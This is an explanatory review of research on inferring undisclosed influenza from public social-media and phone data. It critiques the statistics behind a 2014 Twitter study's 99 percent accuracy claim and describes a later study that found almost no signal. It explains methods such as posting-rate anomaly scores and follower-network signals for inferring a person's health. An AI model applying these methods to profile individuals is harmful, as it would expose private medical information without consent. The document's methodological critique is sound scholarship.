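# Inferring undisclosed illness from public social-media posts, and what it implies for testing language models

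## What it means to infer an illness that nobody mentioned

Inferring undisclosed illness from social media means working out from a person's public posts and activity that they were ill at a particular time, even though none of the posts mention it. It is a form of attribute inference, which means deriving a personal fact from material that does not state it. Researchers have mostly tested this on influenza because it is common, starts suddenly, passes in about a week and can be detected by a laboratory test. Their results disagree. *On the Ground Validation of Online Diagnosis with Twitter and Medical Records* (Bodnar, Barclay and colleagues, 2014) reported more than 99 percent accuracy in diagnosing Twitter users, even those who never discussed their health. *Comparison of Social Media, Syndromic Surveillance, and Microbiologic Acute Respiratory Infection Data* (Daughton, Chunara and Paul,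 2020) used records that dated illnesses more accurately and found almost no signal.

Suppose a student who normally posts five or six times a day catches the flu in February. For a week she posts once or twice a day, about a television series and a late assignment, and then she returns to her usual rate. She never says why she posted less. Could someone who sees only her public account tell that she had the flu?

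Madan, Cebrian and colleagues (2010), in *Social Sensing for Epidimiological Behavior Change*, studied a close real-world version of this case, using phone data instead of posts. They followed about 70 residents of one undergraduate dormitory from February to April 2009. Software on the phones logged calls, texts, nearby Bluetooth devices and Wi-Fi access points, and asked each resident every morning about symptoms and mood. An epidemiologist identified twelve cases of influenza from the answers. Students with influenza moved around less, and their face-to-face contacts became less varied. Students who felt sad, lonely or depressed also withdrew, and the researchers found a fall in total calls and texts for them but not for students with influenza. Runny noses were associated with more calls and texts. The analysis had 282 observations of low mood and 54 of influenza. A quiet week in that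 dormitory was therefore weak evidence of flu, since low mood was both more common and more clearly linked to going quiet.

### Three tasks that share a name

People use "detecting illness from posts" for three quite different tasks.

One task is to recognize a stated illness. When a student posts a self-disclosure such as "in bed with flu, send soup", an observer only has to understand her. Software can still get this wrong, because people also write about flu when they don't have it, for example to say they hope not to catch it or to pass on news of a celebrity who has it. In *Detecting influenza outbreaks by analyzing Twitter messages*, Culotta (2010) got poor results from the word "fever", partly because so many people were declaring that they had "Bieber fever".

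Another is inferring an illness from indirect wording. Suppose the student writes "day three of toast and daytime TV" and, later, "can anyone send me Tuesday's notes?" She has not said that she is ill. An observer might suspect it, but might equally suspect a hangover, a break-up or a sprained ankle. The observer has to weigh these explanations against each other, which plain reading doesn't require. The border between inference and plain reading is blurry, though, since a post about a doctor's appointment partly states that the writer is ill.

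The remaining task is to infer an illness from a person's posting behavior or contacts, when what they wrote may offer no evidence. The inference relies on an anomaly signal, such as a drop in how often they post, or a network signal, such as a run of flu complaints from connected accounts. An anomaly can only be identified by comparison with the person's usual behavior, so the observer needs weeks of their posting history from before the illness.

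The first task doesn't cover the student in the example, so a system could read every self-disclosure on the platform correctly and still do no better than chance on her. Her late assignment is very little evidence for the second task, which leaves her posting rate and her friends.

### Counting cases and diagnosing a person

Most of the early research on flu and Twitter tried to reproduce the weekly flu figures of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which come from doctors' practices and arrive a week or two late. Culotta analysed more than 500 million tweets and found that the weekly share containing the word "flu" had a correlation of 0.84 with the CDC's figures on weeks held back for testing, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in perfect step. Adding a handful of terms raised the correlation to 0.95. The phrase "flu shot" also scored above 0.90, even though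 tweeting about a flu shot is not a sign of having the flu.

Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013), in *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*, built filters to separate tweets about actual infections from general talk about flu. Their weekly counts reached a correlation of 0.93 with the CDC's national figures, although their first filter, which picked out health-related tweets, caught only 32 percent of them. If a filter misses two thirds of the relevant tweets every week, the curve is a third of its proper height but keeps its shape, and correlation measures only the shape. The researchers also had people label whether each infection tweet was about its author or somebody else, but left that label out of the final system. It hardly matters for a national count, but a diagnosis has to identify who is ill.

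A model may match the national flu curve well even when its inputs have nothing to do with flu. Bodnar and Salathé (2013), in *Validating Models for Disease Detection Using Twitter*, tested several models separately with flu tweets, zombie tweets and randomly generated sine waves. For one common type of model, the average correlation with national flu levels was 0.76 with flu tweets, 0.74 with zombie tweets and 0.88 with sine waves. Flu levels change smoothly from week to week, so a model with enough wavy inputs can fill in a missing week from its neighbors without learning anything about illness. Estimates based on counts can also get national flu levels wrong. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic in the United States and put the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates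 for the United States through Transformation*.

Vigfusson, Karlsson and colleagues (2021), in *Cell-phone traces reveal infection-associated behavioral change*, linked the phone records of 1,434 people in Iceland to the dates on which doctors diagnosed them with flu-like illness in 2009. They compared each person's day with the same weekday over the previous ten weeks. On the day after diagnosis, people placed about two or three fewer calls than usual, spent 41 to 66 seconds longer on the average call, and connected to slightly fewer phone towers. These effects are real, but they are averages. The researchers stress that individuals varied widely around them, and judged the data best suited to studying groups. Concluding that our student has flu because flu patients as a group go quiet would be an example of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a group's average applies to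 each of its members.

Inferring illness in one person also means working with less data. A national count draws on thousands of posts a week, while the student wrote perhaps ten in the week she was ill. *360 Quantified Self* (2015) notes that such sparse data is a far greater problem for monitoring individuals than for public-health statistics.

### How researchers build and score a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, here "ill" and "not ill". It computes a score from features of each case, such as word counts or the number of posts that week, and flags cases that score above a threshold. To build one, researchers start with cases whose category they already know. They use some of these, the training data, to adjust the program, and then measure how well it classifies others that were not used in training, the test data.

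When a study has few cases, setting some aside for testing leaves even fewer for training. Cross-validation lets researchers use every case for both, in different rounds. In tenfold cross-validation, they divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on each part once. Leave-one-out cross-validation does the same with a single case at a time.

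How researchers split the data into training and test sets can change the score a great deal. When Bodnar and Salathé held out random weeks, their flu-tweet model reached the 0.76 given above. When they held out a whole region of the country instead, the same type of model reached only 0.45. A similar problem can arise with individuals. If some of the student's weeks are in the training data and others are in the test data, the classifier may learn her habits instead of signs of her flu. This is a case of data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the classifier during training and inflates its score.

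Now suppose a classifier examines 10,000 students in one week, and 100 of them have influenza. That share, 1 percent, is the base rate. The results might look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not ill | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of ill people whom the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the illness whom it does not flag, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95 percent. Precision is the share of flagged people who are ill, here 90 of 585, or about 15 percent. So although the classifier has high recall and specificity, more than five out of six people it flags do not have influenza.

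Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the table:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

With these numbers, precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154. The ill group is so small that even a 5 percent error rate among everyone else produces more false positives than true positives. Raising precision to one half at this base rate, with recall unchanged, would require a specificity of about 99.1 percent.

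A base rate of 1 percent is reasonable for a busy week of flu season but too high for an average one. CDC's *Key Facts About Influenza (Flu)* gives a median of 8.8 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 getting sick with influenza over a season. Spread evenly over twenty weeks, that is a little over 0.4 percent a week, though the rate is higher at the peak. In an average week, the same classifier's precision would drop to about 7 percent.

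The accuracy assumed for the imagined classifier is also generous. US regulators require rapid influenza tests, which use a swab from the patient's nose or throat, to reach only 80 percent recall and 95 percent specificity against the best laboratory method. A large share of their positive results are also wrong when few of the people tested are ill. By the figures in CDC's *Rapid Diagnostic Testing for Influenza*, when 2.5 percent of the people tested have influenza and the test has 98 percent specificity, only 39 to 56 percent of positive results are correct. Doctors partly avoid this problem by testing people who already have symptoms, among whom flu is much more common, but someone scanning public accounts doesn't start with such a group.

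Accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, doesn't reveal this problem. The classifier in the table classifies 9,495 of 10,000 students correctly, or roughly 95 percent. A program that declared everybody healthy would be correct for about 9,900 of them, or 99 percent, without finding anyone who is ill. For this reason, Madan and colleagues reported recall and precision for the ill class instead of accuracy.

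Many studies report the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots recall against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves. Kallner (2017), in *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, describes the area as the probability of correct ranking, which is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen ill person higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A program that guesses or calls everybody healthy gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1, so the AUC shows whether there is any signal at all. But it compares one ill person with one healthy person, while in our example there are 99 students without the flu for every student who has it. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that the curve behind the AUC can look deceptively good when one group far outnumbers the other, and they recommend plotting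 precision against recall.

### Who was really ill?

All the numbers above depend on an independent record of who had the flu, called the ground truth. Each way of getting that record leaves something out.

- A clinic record misses people who never went to a doctor, some of whom then end up in the "healthy" comparison group.
- A laboratory test misses infections when the test is weak or the swab comes late; most rapid tests in doctors' offices detect only about 50 to 70 percent of cases, according to CDC's *Overview of Influenza Testing Methods*.
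- A symptom survey misses the cause, since other infections bring on the same fever and cough, and Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, caution that flu-like illness does not necessarily track influenza infection.
- The person's own post misses everyone who kept quiet, and its date may not be the date of the illness.
- A reader's guess misses whatever the posts do not show, because it records an impression of the person and not their health.

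The last two kinds of ground truth are easy to collect but close to useless for undisclosed illness. A researcher can find people who announced a diagnosis, delete the announcement and ask a classifier to recover it, but those people are still disclosers and may have dropped other hints. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026), a study of eight conditions on Reddit, acknowledges that removing the chosen post may leave other disclosures in the person's timeline, and that the post does not mark the date of diagnosis. A reader's guess is worse, because if our student fooled the reader, the ground truth will list her as healthy and a classifier that correctly flagged her would be marked wrong.

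### The question for language models

For every classifier described so far, specialists had to find patients, gather their posts, choose the features and train a program for that one purpose. Bodnar and colleagues collected about 31 million tweets, most of them from their participants' contacts. To catch subtler wording, they also read and rated the 1,609 tweets that ill users had posted in the month of their illness. They did this by hand rather than with language software because there were so few tweets, and they noted that hand-rating would not be practical for larger sets.

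A general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, needs none of that preparation. Anyone can paste in a few months of someone's posts and ask whether the writer was ill in February, and researchers have already used such models to guess other personal traits from posts. These models have probably improved most at recognizing stated illness and indirect wording. The improvement is less obvious for posting behavior and contacts, because the user must still supply the dates, the person's usual routine and the friends' posts. A better model also doesn't change the base rate. Does a general model now do with little effort what once took a purpose-built classifier, and does it do so even for a student who wrote nothing about being ill?

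## Clinic records and Twitter: the 2014 influenza study and its 99 percent figure

In 2014, Bodnar and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University described a purpose-built classifier for detecting influenza from Twitter. They built it from clinic records, which most earlier research on flu and Twitter lacked, and it combined text, anomaly and network signals. A language model would have to do extremely well to match its 99 percent score, which appears in a small table near the end of the paper. However, the number of ill people in the data falls as the study proceeds, and several of the researchers' choices could have raised the score.

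### From patients to accounts

The university's health service gave the researchers information on 104 people professionally diagnosed with influenza in the 2012–13 season and 122 people without such a diagnosis. Most were students, and 72 percent were between 18 and 22. To protect patients' privacy, the health service disclosed only the month of each diagnosis.

Flu lasts about a week, so most of a patient's posts in her "ill" month came from days when she was well. A student who saw a doctor on January 30 would have been ill mostly in February, which would count as a healthy month in the records.

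The researchers had Twitter names for 119 of the 226 participants. Fifteen of the accounts no longer existed, had been banned or were private, which left 104. (The number of patients was also 104, by coincidence.) They downloaded up to 3,000 recent tweets from each account, and dropped two accounts that posted so often that 3,000 tweets covered only a few days. This gave them 37,599 tweets from participants, or about 360 per account. They also gathered tweets from 913,082 accounts belonging to contacts.

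Only 35 participants tweeted during the month in which they had flu. Bodnar and colleagues kept patients who posted nothing that month in the control group, so the "healthy" group included people with a confirmed diagnosis. The researchers do not say how many. If patients were as common among the accounts as among the participants, about 48 of the 104 accounts belonged to patients, and about 13 of those ended up as controls.

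### What the ill students wrote

The researchers started with seven words that an expert might pick: flu, influenza, sick, cough, cold, medicine and fever. For each word they calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a tweet contains the word in illness months with the odds in other months. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both, and the ratio for "flu" was 40.

They published each word's total and its odds ratio, but not how its uses divided between illness months and other months. Those counts can be worked out, because 1,609 of the 37,599 tweets came from illness months and only one split of each total gives the published ratio:

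| Word | Tweets in illness months | Tweets in other months | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| flu | 16 | 9 | 40.1 |
| fever | 7 | 6 | 26.2 |
| medicine | 3 | 6 | 11.2 |
| sick | 24 | 104 | 5.2 |
| cough | 3 | 15 | 4.5 |
| cold | 5 | 77 | 1.5 |
| influenza | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The large ratios rest on very small counts. "Flu" appeared in 1 percent of the tweets from illness months. "Sick" was more common, but more than four in five tweets containing it came from months without a flu diagnosis. The paper's text reports a significant effect for six of the seven words, but its table supports only five, since neither "cold" nor "influenza" comes close to significance.

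The researchers also selected words automatically. They ranked the 12,393 most common words in their data by information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about whether the person is ill. They then trained classifiers on the top 10, 100 or 1,000 words. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.85, higher than any other single method in the study.

Some of the top thirty words are plausibly related to flu, such as "flu", "sick", "health" and the stem of "recover". Others have no obvious connection, such as "salt", "riot", "prayer" and a common insult. Ten of the thirty have nearly the same ratio of use in illness months to use in other months, 26.8, as would be expected if each word appeared only a few times. Chance alone can produce a list like this. If none of the 12,393 words were related to flu, up to about 120 would still pass a one-in-a-hundred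 significance test.

Finally, people read the tweets. Of the 1,609 from illness months, 58 mentioned that the writer was ill, and these came from 17 of the 35 users. The paper's main claim depends on the other 18, who did not disclose their illness. The often-repeated finding that about half of ill users disclose comes from this count of 17 out of 35. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

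Bodnar and colleagues treated human reading as close to 100 percent accurate for judging tweets, and reported no false alarms among 66 healthy users. But they read every tweet from the illness months and only a random 1,609 of the roughly 36,000 others. By the counts above, only nine tweets containing "flu" came from outside the illness months, and a sample of that size would be expected to include fewer than one of them. Finding no false alarms in the sample is therefore weak evidence that there were none in the full set.

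### A change in posting rate

The anomaly signal is the one most relevant to the student who goes quiet for a week and never says why. For each user, the researchers counted the tweets in every month, left out months with fewer than ten, and calculated a z-score for each remaining month:

$$z = \frac{|x - \bar{x}|}{\hat{s}}$$

Here $x$ is the number of tweets in the month, $\bar{x}$ is the user's monthly average, and $\hat{s}$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the user's monthly totals normally vary. The z-score is therefore the number of standard deviations between the month's total and the user's average. The researchers classified a month as ill if $z$ was above 1.411, a cutoff they chose by leave-one-out cross-validation.

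Suppose the student usually posts 165 times a month. In her flu week she posts about 10 times instead of 38, which brings that month's total to 137. If her monthly totals have a standard deviation of 25, then z is 28/25, or 1.1, and the method misses her. It would catch her only if her standard deviation were below 20. Her posting falls sharply that week, but the monthly total also includes three ordinary weeks, so it falls by a much smaller proportion.

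The formula also takes an absolute value, so an unusually active month counts as evidence of illness just as much as an unusually quiet one. The ten-tweet minimum excludes the quietest months. And if the average and standard deviation include the month under test, as the paper's wording suggests, a user with $n$ usable months can never score above $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$. For three months that maximum is 1.15, so the method could not flag such a user however abruptly she stopped posting.

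These were the results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness months | 14 | 25 | 39 |
| Other months | 27 | 192 | 219 |
| Total | 41 | 217 | 258 |

The z-scores in illness months did differ from those in other months by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.013), so there was some signal. It was weak, with an AUC of 0.62. The table gives a recall of 14/39, or 36 percent, and a specificity of 192/219, or 88 percent. About a third of the flagged months were illness months, but 15 percent of all the months in the table were. At a base rate of 1 percent, the same recall and specificity give

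$$\frac{0.359 \times 0.01}{0.359 \times 0.01 + 0.123 \times 0.99} \approx 0.029$$

or about 3 percent precision. Someone who scanned public accounts this way would wrongly flag about 34 people for every one with flu.

In an interview republished by MassDevice, Bodnar said that a drop in posting of more than one standard deviation raised the likelihood of illness by 28.54 percent. If he meant a relative increase, a 1 percent chance of flu would rise to about 1.3 percent.

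The table also has 39 illness months, although only 35 users tweeted at all in the month of their illness. Requiring at least ten tweets should have made the number smaller. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy. Some patients may have counted as ill in two months, or this analysis may have used a slightly different set of accounts.

### Posts by followers and followed accounts

For the network signal, Bodnar and colleagues applied the same keyword methods to tweets from each participant's contacts. They analysed two streams per participant, one from her followers and one from the accounts she followed. They divided the word counts by the total amount of text so having many talkative contacts would not by itself make someone look ill.

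Most of the classifiers found some signal in posts from both a person's followers and the accounts that person followed, but followers' posts worked better. The researchers suggest that this is because people follow celebrities and news organizations, which rarely follow them back. A newspaper's tweets about a flu outbreak are not evidence about any particular reader. Followers are more likely to be roommates or classmates, who could have infected the person.

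That explanation is sensible, but the statistical evidence behind the comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers ran tenfold cross-validation 100 times for each classifier and then tested whether the AUCs differed. The test had more than 109,000 data points, all from the same hundred or so participants. Repeating the cross-validation shows that a result doesn't depend on one lucky split, but it doesn't add participants. The choice between followers and followed accounts explained only about 1 percent of the variation in AUC, and the choice of algorithm about 7 percent. Nearly all the rest was variation between runs.

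It is also unclear how much of the network signal concerned the individual participant. The researchers collected nearly 8,800 contacts per participant on average, few of whom can have been personal friends. When flu is going around, more people complain about it in almost everyone's network. A classifier could detect flu season from these complaints, but that wouldn't distinguish an ill student from a healthy one.

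### Combining five classifiers

The researchers now had five ways to detect illness: expert keywords, mined keywords, human reading, posting rate and network posts. None was close to 99 percent accurate. Finally, they built a meta-classifier, which uses the outputs of other classifiers as its inputs. It takes the five scores for each case, not the tweets themselves, and learns which combinations of scores go with illness.

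The reason for this is that the methods might fail on different people. A student who stops posting leaves no text for a keyword classifier to analyze, but her silence may show up in her posting rate. Another might post as usual while several of her followers come down with flu.

The researchers picked the version with the highest AUC from each of the five approaches. They fed the predictions of these five versions into five kinds of meta-classifier, which they scored by leave-one-out cross-validation. The two boosting methods, AdaBoost and LogitBoost, build a series of very simple rules, with each new rule focused on the cases that earlier rules misclassified.

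| Meta-classifier | AUC | Accuracy | Errors, if there were 644 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.9961 | 99.53% | 3 |
| LogitBoost | 0.9986 | 99.22% | 5 |
| Decision tree | 0.9877 | 99.22% | 5 |
| Weighted voting | 0.9783 | 93.17% | 44 |
| Bayesian | 0.9078 | 92.08% | 51 |

The last column is not in the paper, which doesn't give the number of test cases. It is calculated from the percentages, using 644, the smallest number of cases that could produce all of them. The study had about 100 users, so the cases can't have been people. They were probably user-months (one user's activity in one calendar month), with a little over six per user.

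If so, the vast majority of the 644 cases were healthy, and a program that called every case healthy would be wrong only on the 35 to 39 illness months, scoring about 94 percent. The weighted-voting and Bayesian meta-classifiers scored lower than that, as did the best single classifier, at 89.72 percent. No whole number of correct cases out of 644 gives 89.72 percent, so that figure may come from a slightly different set.

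AdaBoost made three errors, while the do-nothing program would make at least 35, so AdaBoost must have identified nearly all the illness months. This was a remarkable result if the evaluation was sound.

### What the figure says about people who kept quiet

Bodnar and colleagues claimed this accuracy even for users who did not mention their health, but the 99.53 percent figure covers all cases together, including the 17 people who had tweeted about being ill and about 600 healthy months. They did not publish a separate score for the 18 people who had not mentioned their health, or a table of the meta-classifier's errors.

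AdaBoost made three errors, so it found at least 15 of the 18 silent patients (83 percent) and possibly all 18. Its recall is still very uncertain because the sample is so small. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval would be 81 percent if it found all 18 and 59 percent if it found 15. Both calculations assume that the patients were typical and that the evaluation was free of data leakage.

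For anyone who wanted to use the system on the public, precision matters more. If recall and specificity were both really 99.5 percent and 1 percent of people had flu, precision would be about 67 percent, so a third of the people flagged would not have flu. That is far better than the anomaly detector's 3 percent, and better than many rapid flu tests would do on people without symptoms. But precision depends heavily on specificity. If all three errors were false alarms, the data would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.4 percent, and at that rate precision would be around 41 percent.

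The system also wasn't automatic, because one of its five inputs was a person's judgment of the tweets. The researchers had the clinic records when they read the tweets, and they chose which months to read in full based on whether the user was ill. They do not explain what value this input took for the thousands of tweets that nobody read. If the default was "not ill", the input could never cause a false alarm in an unread month.

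### Where data leakage could have entered

The best of the five inputs had an AUC of 0.85, so the combined score of 99.53 percent may reflect data leakage. Leakage could have entered in several places.

One problem is the choice of keywords. Bodnar and colleagues describe ranking the 12,393 words by how well they predicted influenza, apparently using the full data, before any cross-validation. If they did, every case helped to choose the words that the classifier would later use to diagnose it. Suppose one ill student was almost the only person to tweet the word "riot", and did so in the month she had flu. Her tweets would put "riot" near the top of the ranking. When cross-validation later holds her out as a test case, the classifier trains without her tweets but still uses keywords chosen partly from them.

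This kind of mistake can have a large effect. In *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, Demircioğlu (2021) analysed ten public sets of measurements from medical scans in two ways. He chose the most predictive measurements either before cross-validation, using all the patients, or afresh inside each round, using only the training patients. Choosing them beforehand raised the best AUC in all ten datasets, by between 0.02 and 0.15. In one set, with 100 prostate cancer patients and 7,105 measurements for each, the AUC rose from 0.85 to a perfect 1.0 and the accuracy from 81 to 98 percent. The inflation tended to be greater when there were fewer cases for each measurement. The Twitter study had about 644 cases and 12,393 words, a ratio low enough to put it at risk of this inflation.

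Label information could also leak from the five classifiers to the meta-classifier. To train a meta-classifier properly, researchers need predictions for cases that the first-stage classifiers haven't seen. If they instead train a first-stage classifier on all the cases and use it to predict those same cases, it can partly memorize the labels, and its predictions will look far more reliable than they would for a new person. Leave-one-out cross-validation at the second stage doesn't fix this, because it withholds the test case's label only from the meta-classifier, and the five scores for that case already partly reflect the label.

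The researchers don't state how they produced the first-stage predictions. They reported an AUC of 0.85 for the mined-keyword classifier, and a classifier that had memorized its cases would probably have scored much higher. This suggests that they used held-out predictions when they scored that classifier on its own. They may well have passed the same predictions to the meta-classifier, but they could have produced its inputs differently.

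Choosing the best version of each approach on the same data used to score it inflates the results somewhat further. The mined-keyword classifier alone had 15 versions, from five algorithms and three lengths of word list, and the highest of 15 scores is partly luck. Small samples make this worse. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, reviewed studies that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people and found that those with smaller samples tended to report higher accuracy.

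### The same person in training and test data

If the cases were user-months, leaving out one case at a time keeps the same user's other months in the training data. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate this problem with a hypothetical test that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 meters per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2, so speed doesn't separate the groups well. But if each person contributes ten recordings and nine are in the training data, the program only has to learn that 0.4 belongs to a healthy person. It scores 100 percent by identifying people, so it would be of little use on someone who wasn't in the training data.

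They found the same effect in real phone-sensor data, where the task was to recognize activities such as walking and sitting. With recordings from two people, splitting the data by recording gave an error rate of 2 percent, while splitting by person gave 27 percent. With all 30 people, splitting by person still gave an error rate of about 7 percent.

This problem probably does less to explain the Twitter result. In the Parkinson's example, a person's label is the same in every recording, so recognizing the person reveals the label. A student with flu is ill in one month and healthy in the others. If the classifier recognized her from her healthy months, it would wrongly label her healthy in the month she was ill. Recognizing users could help it avoid false alarms among people who never had flu, but it wouldn't help find the 18 silent patients.

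Splitting by person is not a complete remedy, as Little argued in a reply, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. In the Twitter study, the calendar would have remained a problem even after such a split.

### The calendar as a stand-in for illness

Flu diagnoses cluster in time. The paper's chart of cases by month, which runs from August to May, has a scale that goes up to 60, so a single month may have supplied around half of the 104 cases. Anything else that students did or talked about in that month would then correlate with illness. The stem of "holiday" is among the thirty best keywords, and students tweet about holidays at particular times of the year whether or not they are ill. Posting rates also change with exams and vacations, and flu talk in the network varies with the season.

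A year earlier, Bodnar and Salathé had warned of this risk in models of national flu levels. Such a model might pick up tweets about unrelated events that happened to coincide with the flu peak, a pattern they would not expect to hold in other years. The 2014 study covered one season at one university, so its data included no other year to check against.

A simple way to control for the season is to compare ill and healthy people within the same month. If the classifier can tell which students had flu in January using only data from that month, the season can't explain its accuracy. The researchers don't report such a comparison. Still, the season can't account for the whole result. Many participants were healthy in the peak month, and a classifier that relied on the date alone would have flagged them too, making far more than three errors.

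### Could weak signals really add up to 99 percent?

The researchers gave an innocent explanation for the jump from 0.85 to above 0.99. Weak signals that fail on different people can be strong when combined. Human reading identified 17 of the 35 ill users with no recorded false alarms, so the other four inputs were needed only to identify the remaining 18.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much those four could achieve. Suppose that each input's scores follow one bell curve for healthy cases and another for ill cases, with the same spread, and let $d$ be the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Then, if the inputs make their mistakes independently,

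$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d_{\text{combined}} = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2 + d_4^2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. An AUC of 0.8544, the score for mined keywords, corresponds to a $d$ of 1.49. The anomaly detector's 0.62 corresponds to 0.44. The researchers gave no AUC for expert keywords or for network posts, but neither can have been higher than the mined keywords' 0.8544, so assume that both matched it. The four together then have a $d$ of 2.62, which gives an AUC of about 0.97.

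That would be an excellent result, and it shows that combining signals could quite possibly bring a big improvement, but it falls short of what the study reported. For LogitBoost to reach 0.9986 overall, its AUC for the 18 silent users must have been about 0.997 or higher. At that level, it would rank a healthy case above a silent ill one in at most about 3 of every 1,000 pairs, compared with about 32 in the calculation.

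The calculation is also generous. The two keyword methods are far from independent, because both rely on words such as "flu" and "sick". The 0.8544 comes from all the ill users, including those who tweeted about being ill. Those users should be much easier for a keyword method to spot than people who never mentioned their illness.

However, real signals need not follow the bell curves that the formula assumes. An input that is useless for most people but decisive for a few combines with other inputs better than the formula allows, and human reading was such an input. If the network posts were decisive for some of the silent users and word choice for others, the reported score could be right. The anomaly detector doesn't seem to have worked this way, since two thirds of the months it flagged were false alarms.

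The 99 percent figure is higher than one would expect from the published signals. Leakage would explain the gap and is a reasonable suspicion, but nobody has shown that it happened, and checking would require the code or the data. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who run Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, have collected 41 papers that report leakage or similar errors in 648 studies across 30 fields. When they investigated research on predicting civil wars, they found leakage in four prominent papers, and they note that a reader could not have caught any of these errors from the papers alone. They also stress that such a failure means the evidence falls short of the accepted standard, or the claim holds more narrowly than its authors thought, not that the claim is wrong.

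### From influenza to HIV, and later work

Bodnar and colleagues ended their paper by warning that similar methods could be applied to stigmatized diseases such as HIV, and that avoiding the subject of an illness no longer seems enough to hide it. In the MassDevice interview, Bodnar said that the team planned to work on HIV, but he thought they probably couldn't diagnose people who didn't know they had the virus.

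That caution is justified because the anomaly method compares an illness month with the same person's healthy months, and someone who has had HIV for years has no recent healthy months. Followers' complaints can also help detect flu, since an outbreak spreads through a dormitory in weeks, but HIV has no obvious equivalent. A classifier for a long-term condition would have to rely mostly on what the person writes, which was the part of this study that worked best for people who disclosed their illness.

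Three of the five researchers continued studying flu in *Modeling individual-level infection dynamics using social network information* (Tuarob, Tucker and colleagues, 2015), which used the flu histories and social network data of 264 students. They added four signals from the students' online interactions to a standard epidemic model, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered and eventually become susceptible again. The extended model was more accurate than the standard one and closely followed national flu estimates, which supports the idea that online contacts carry some information about who gets infected. Unlike the 2014 study, this one modeled how an infection spreads through a group and did not try to diagnose people who hadn't disclosed their illness.

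No one appears to have published a replication of the 99 percent result or a critique that reanalyses the original data. In 2020, Daughton and colleagues reported finding almost no signal. They described their work as the first attempt, to their knowledge, to validate infectious disease observations in social media against ground truth, and did not cite the 2014 study.

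## Weekly symptom reports: a later study that found almost no signal

Unlike the 2014 researchers, Daughton and colleagues knew to within about a week when people had felt ill. Their data came from GoViral, an American project whose volunteers filled in online symptom surveys and swabbed their own noses when they were sick. The surveys also picked up colds and other mild illnesses that people rarely take to a clinic. The classifiers still did barely better than guessing, even though better dates should have made it easier to spot an illness in someone's tweets.

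### Volunteers, surveys and swabs

GoViral began in Massachusetts in the winter of 2013–14. *Surveillance of Acute Respiratory Infections Using Community-Submitted Symptoms and Specimens* (Goff, Rowe and colleagues, 2015) describes that first season, when 295 people enrolled and received a kit with a nasal swab and a saliva tube. Volunteers sent back 71 sets of samples, and the laboratory found a virus in about half of them.

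Symptoms were a poor guide to influenza. Twelve people reported the standard profile of flu-like illness, a fever with a cough or sore throat. Two of them had influenza, five had other viruses and five tested negative for everything. Six of the eight people with confirmed influenza reported no fever. In *Predicting Acute Respiratory Infections from Participatory Data*, Ray and Chunara (2017) later trained classifiers to predict from GoViral volunteers' symptoms whether the laboratory would find any respiratory infection. The highest precision was 64 percent and the highest recall was 59 percent, each from a different combination of symptoms.

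In August 2016 the project started asking volunteers for their Twitter names, and 396 people gave one. Of those accounts, 84 were private, empty or nonexistent, and only 186 of the 396 people ever returned a survey. The researchers also needed at least one survey with symptoms and one without from each person, which left 81 people. Their average age was 41, and together they had posted 51,141 tweets and returned 343 surveys.

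A survey response counted as "ill" if it listed at least one symptom, so a headache or tiredness was enough. The paper's title mentions microbiologic data, but its classifiers predict the survey answers, and it reports no swab results. The paper therefore tests whether tweets reveal that someone felt unwell, a much broader question than whether they had influenza.

### Two tweets about being ill

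The researchers first looked for tweets in which participants said they felt ill. They searched for more than 50 words, including "flu", "throat", "feeling" and the names of cold medicines, and read the 436 tweets that matched. They accepted 26 as real descriptions of feeling ill with no other explanation, such as surgery or alcohol. Only two of the 26 fell within a week of a survey in which the participant reported symptoms.

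The paper compares these two tweets with 426 reports of illness, although elsewhere it counts 417 surveys with symptoms. Both numbers are too high for the 81 people in the analysis, who returned only 343 surveys in total. Each person returned at least one survey with symptoms and one without, so between 81 and 262 of their surveys reported symptoms. If the two tweets came from this group, as the abstract states, people disclosed an illness for about 0.8 to 2.5 percent of the surveys that reported symptoms.

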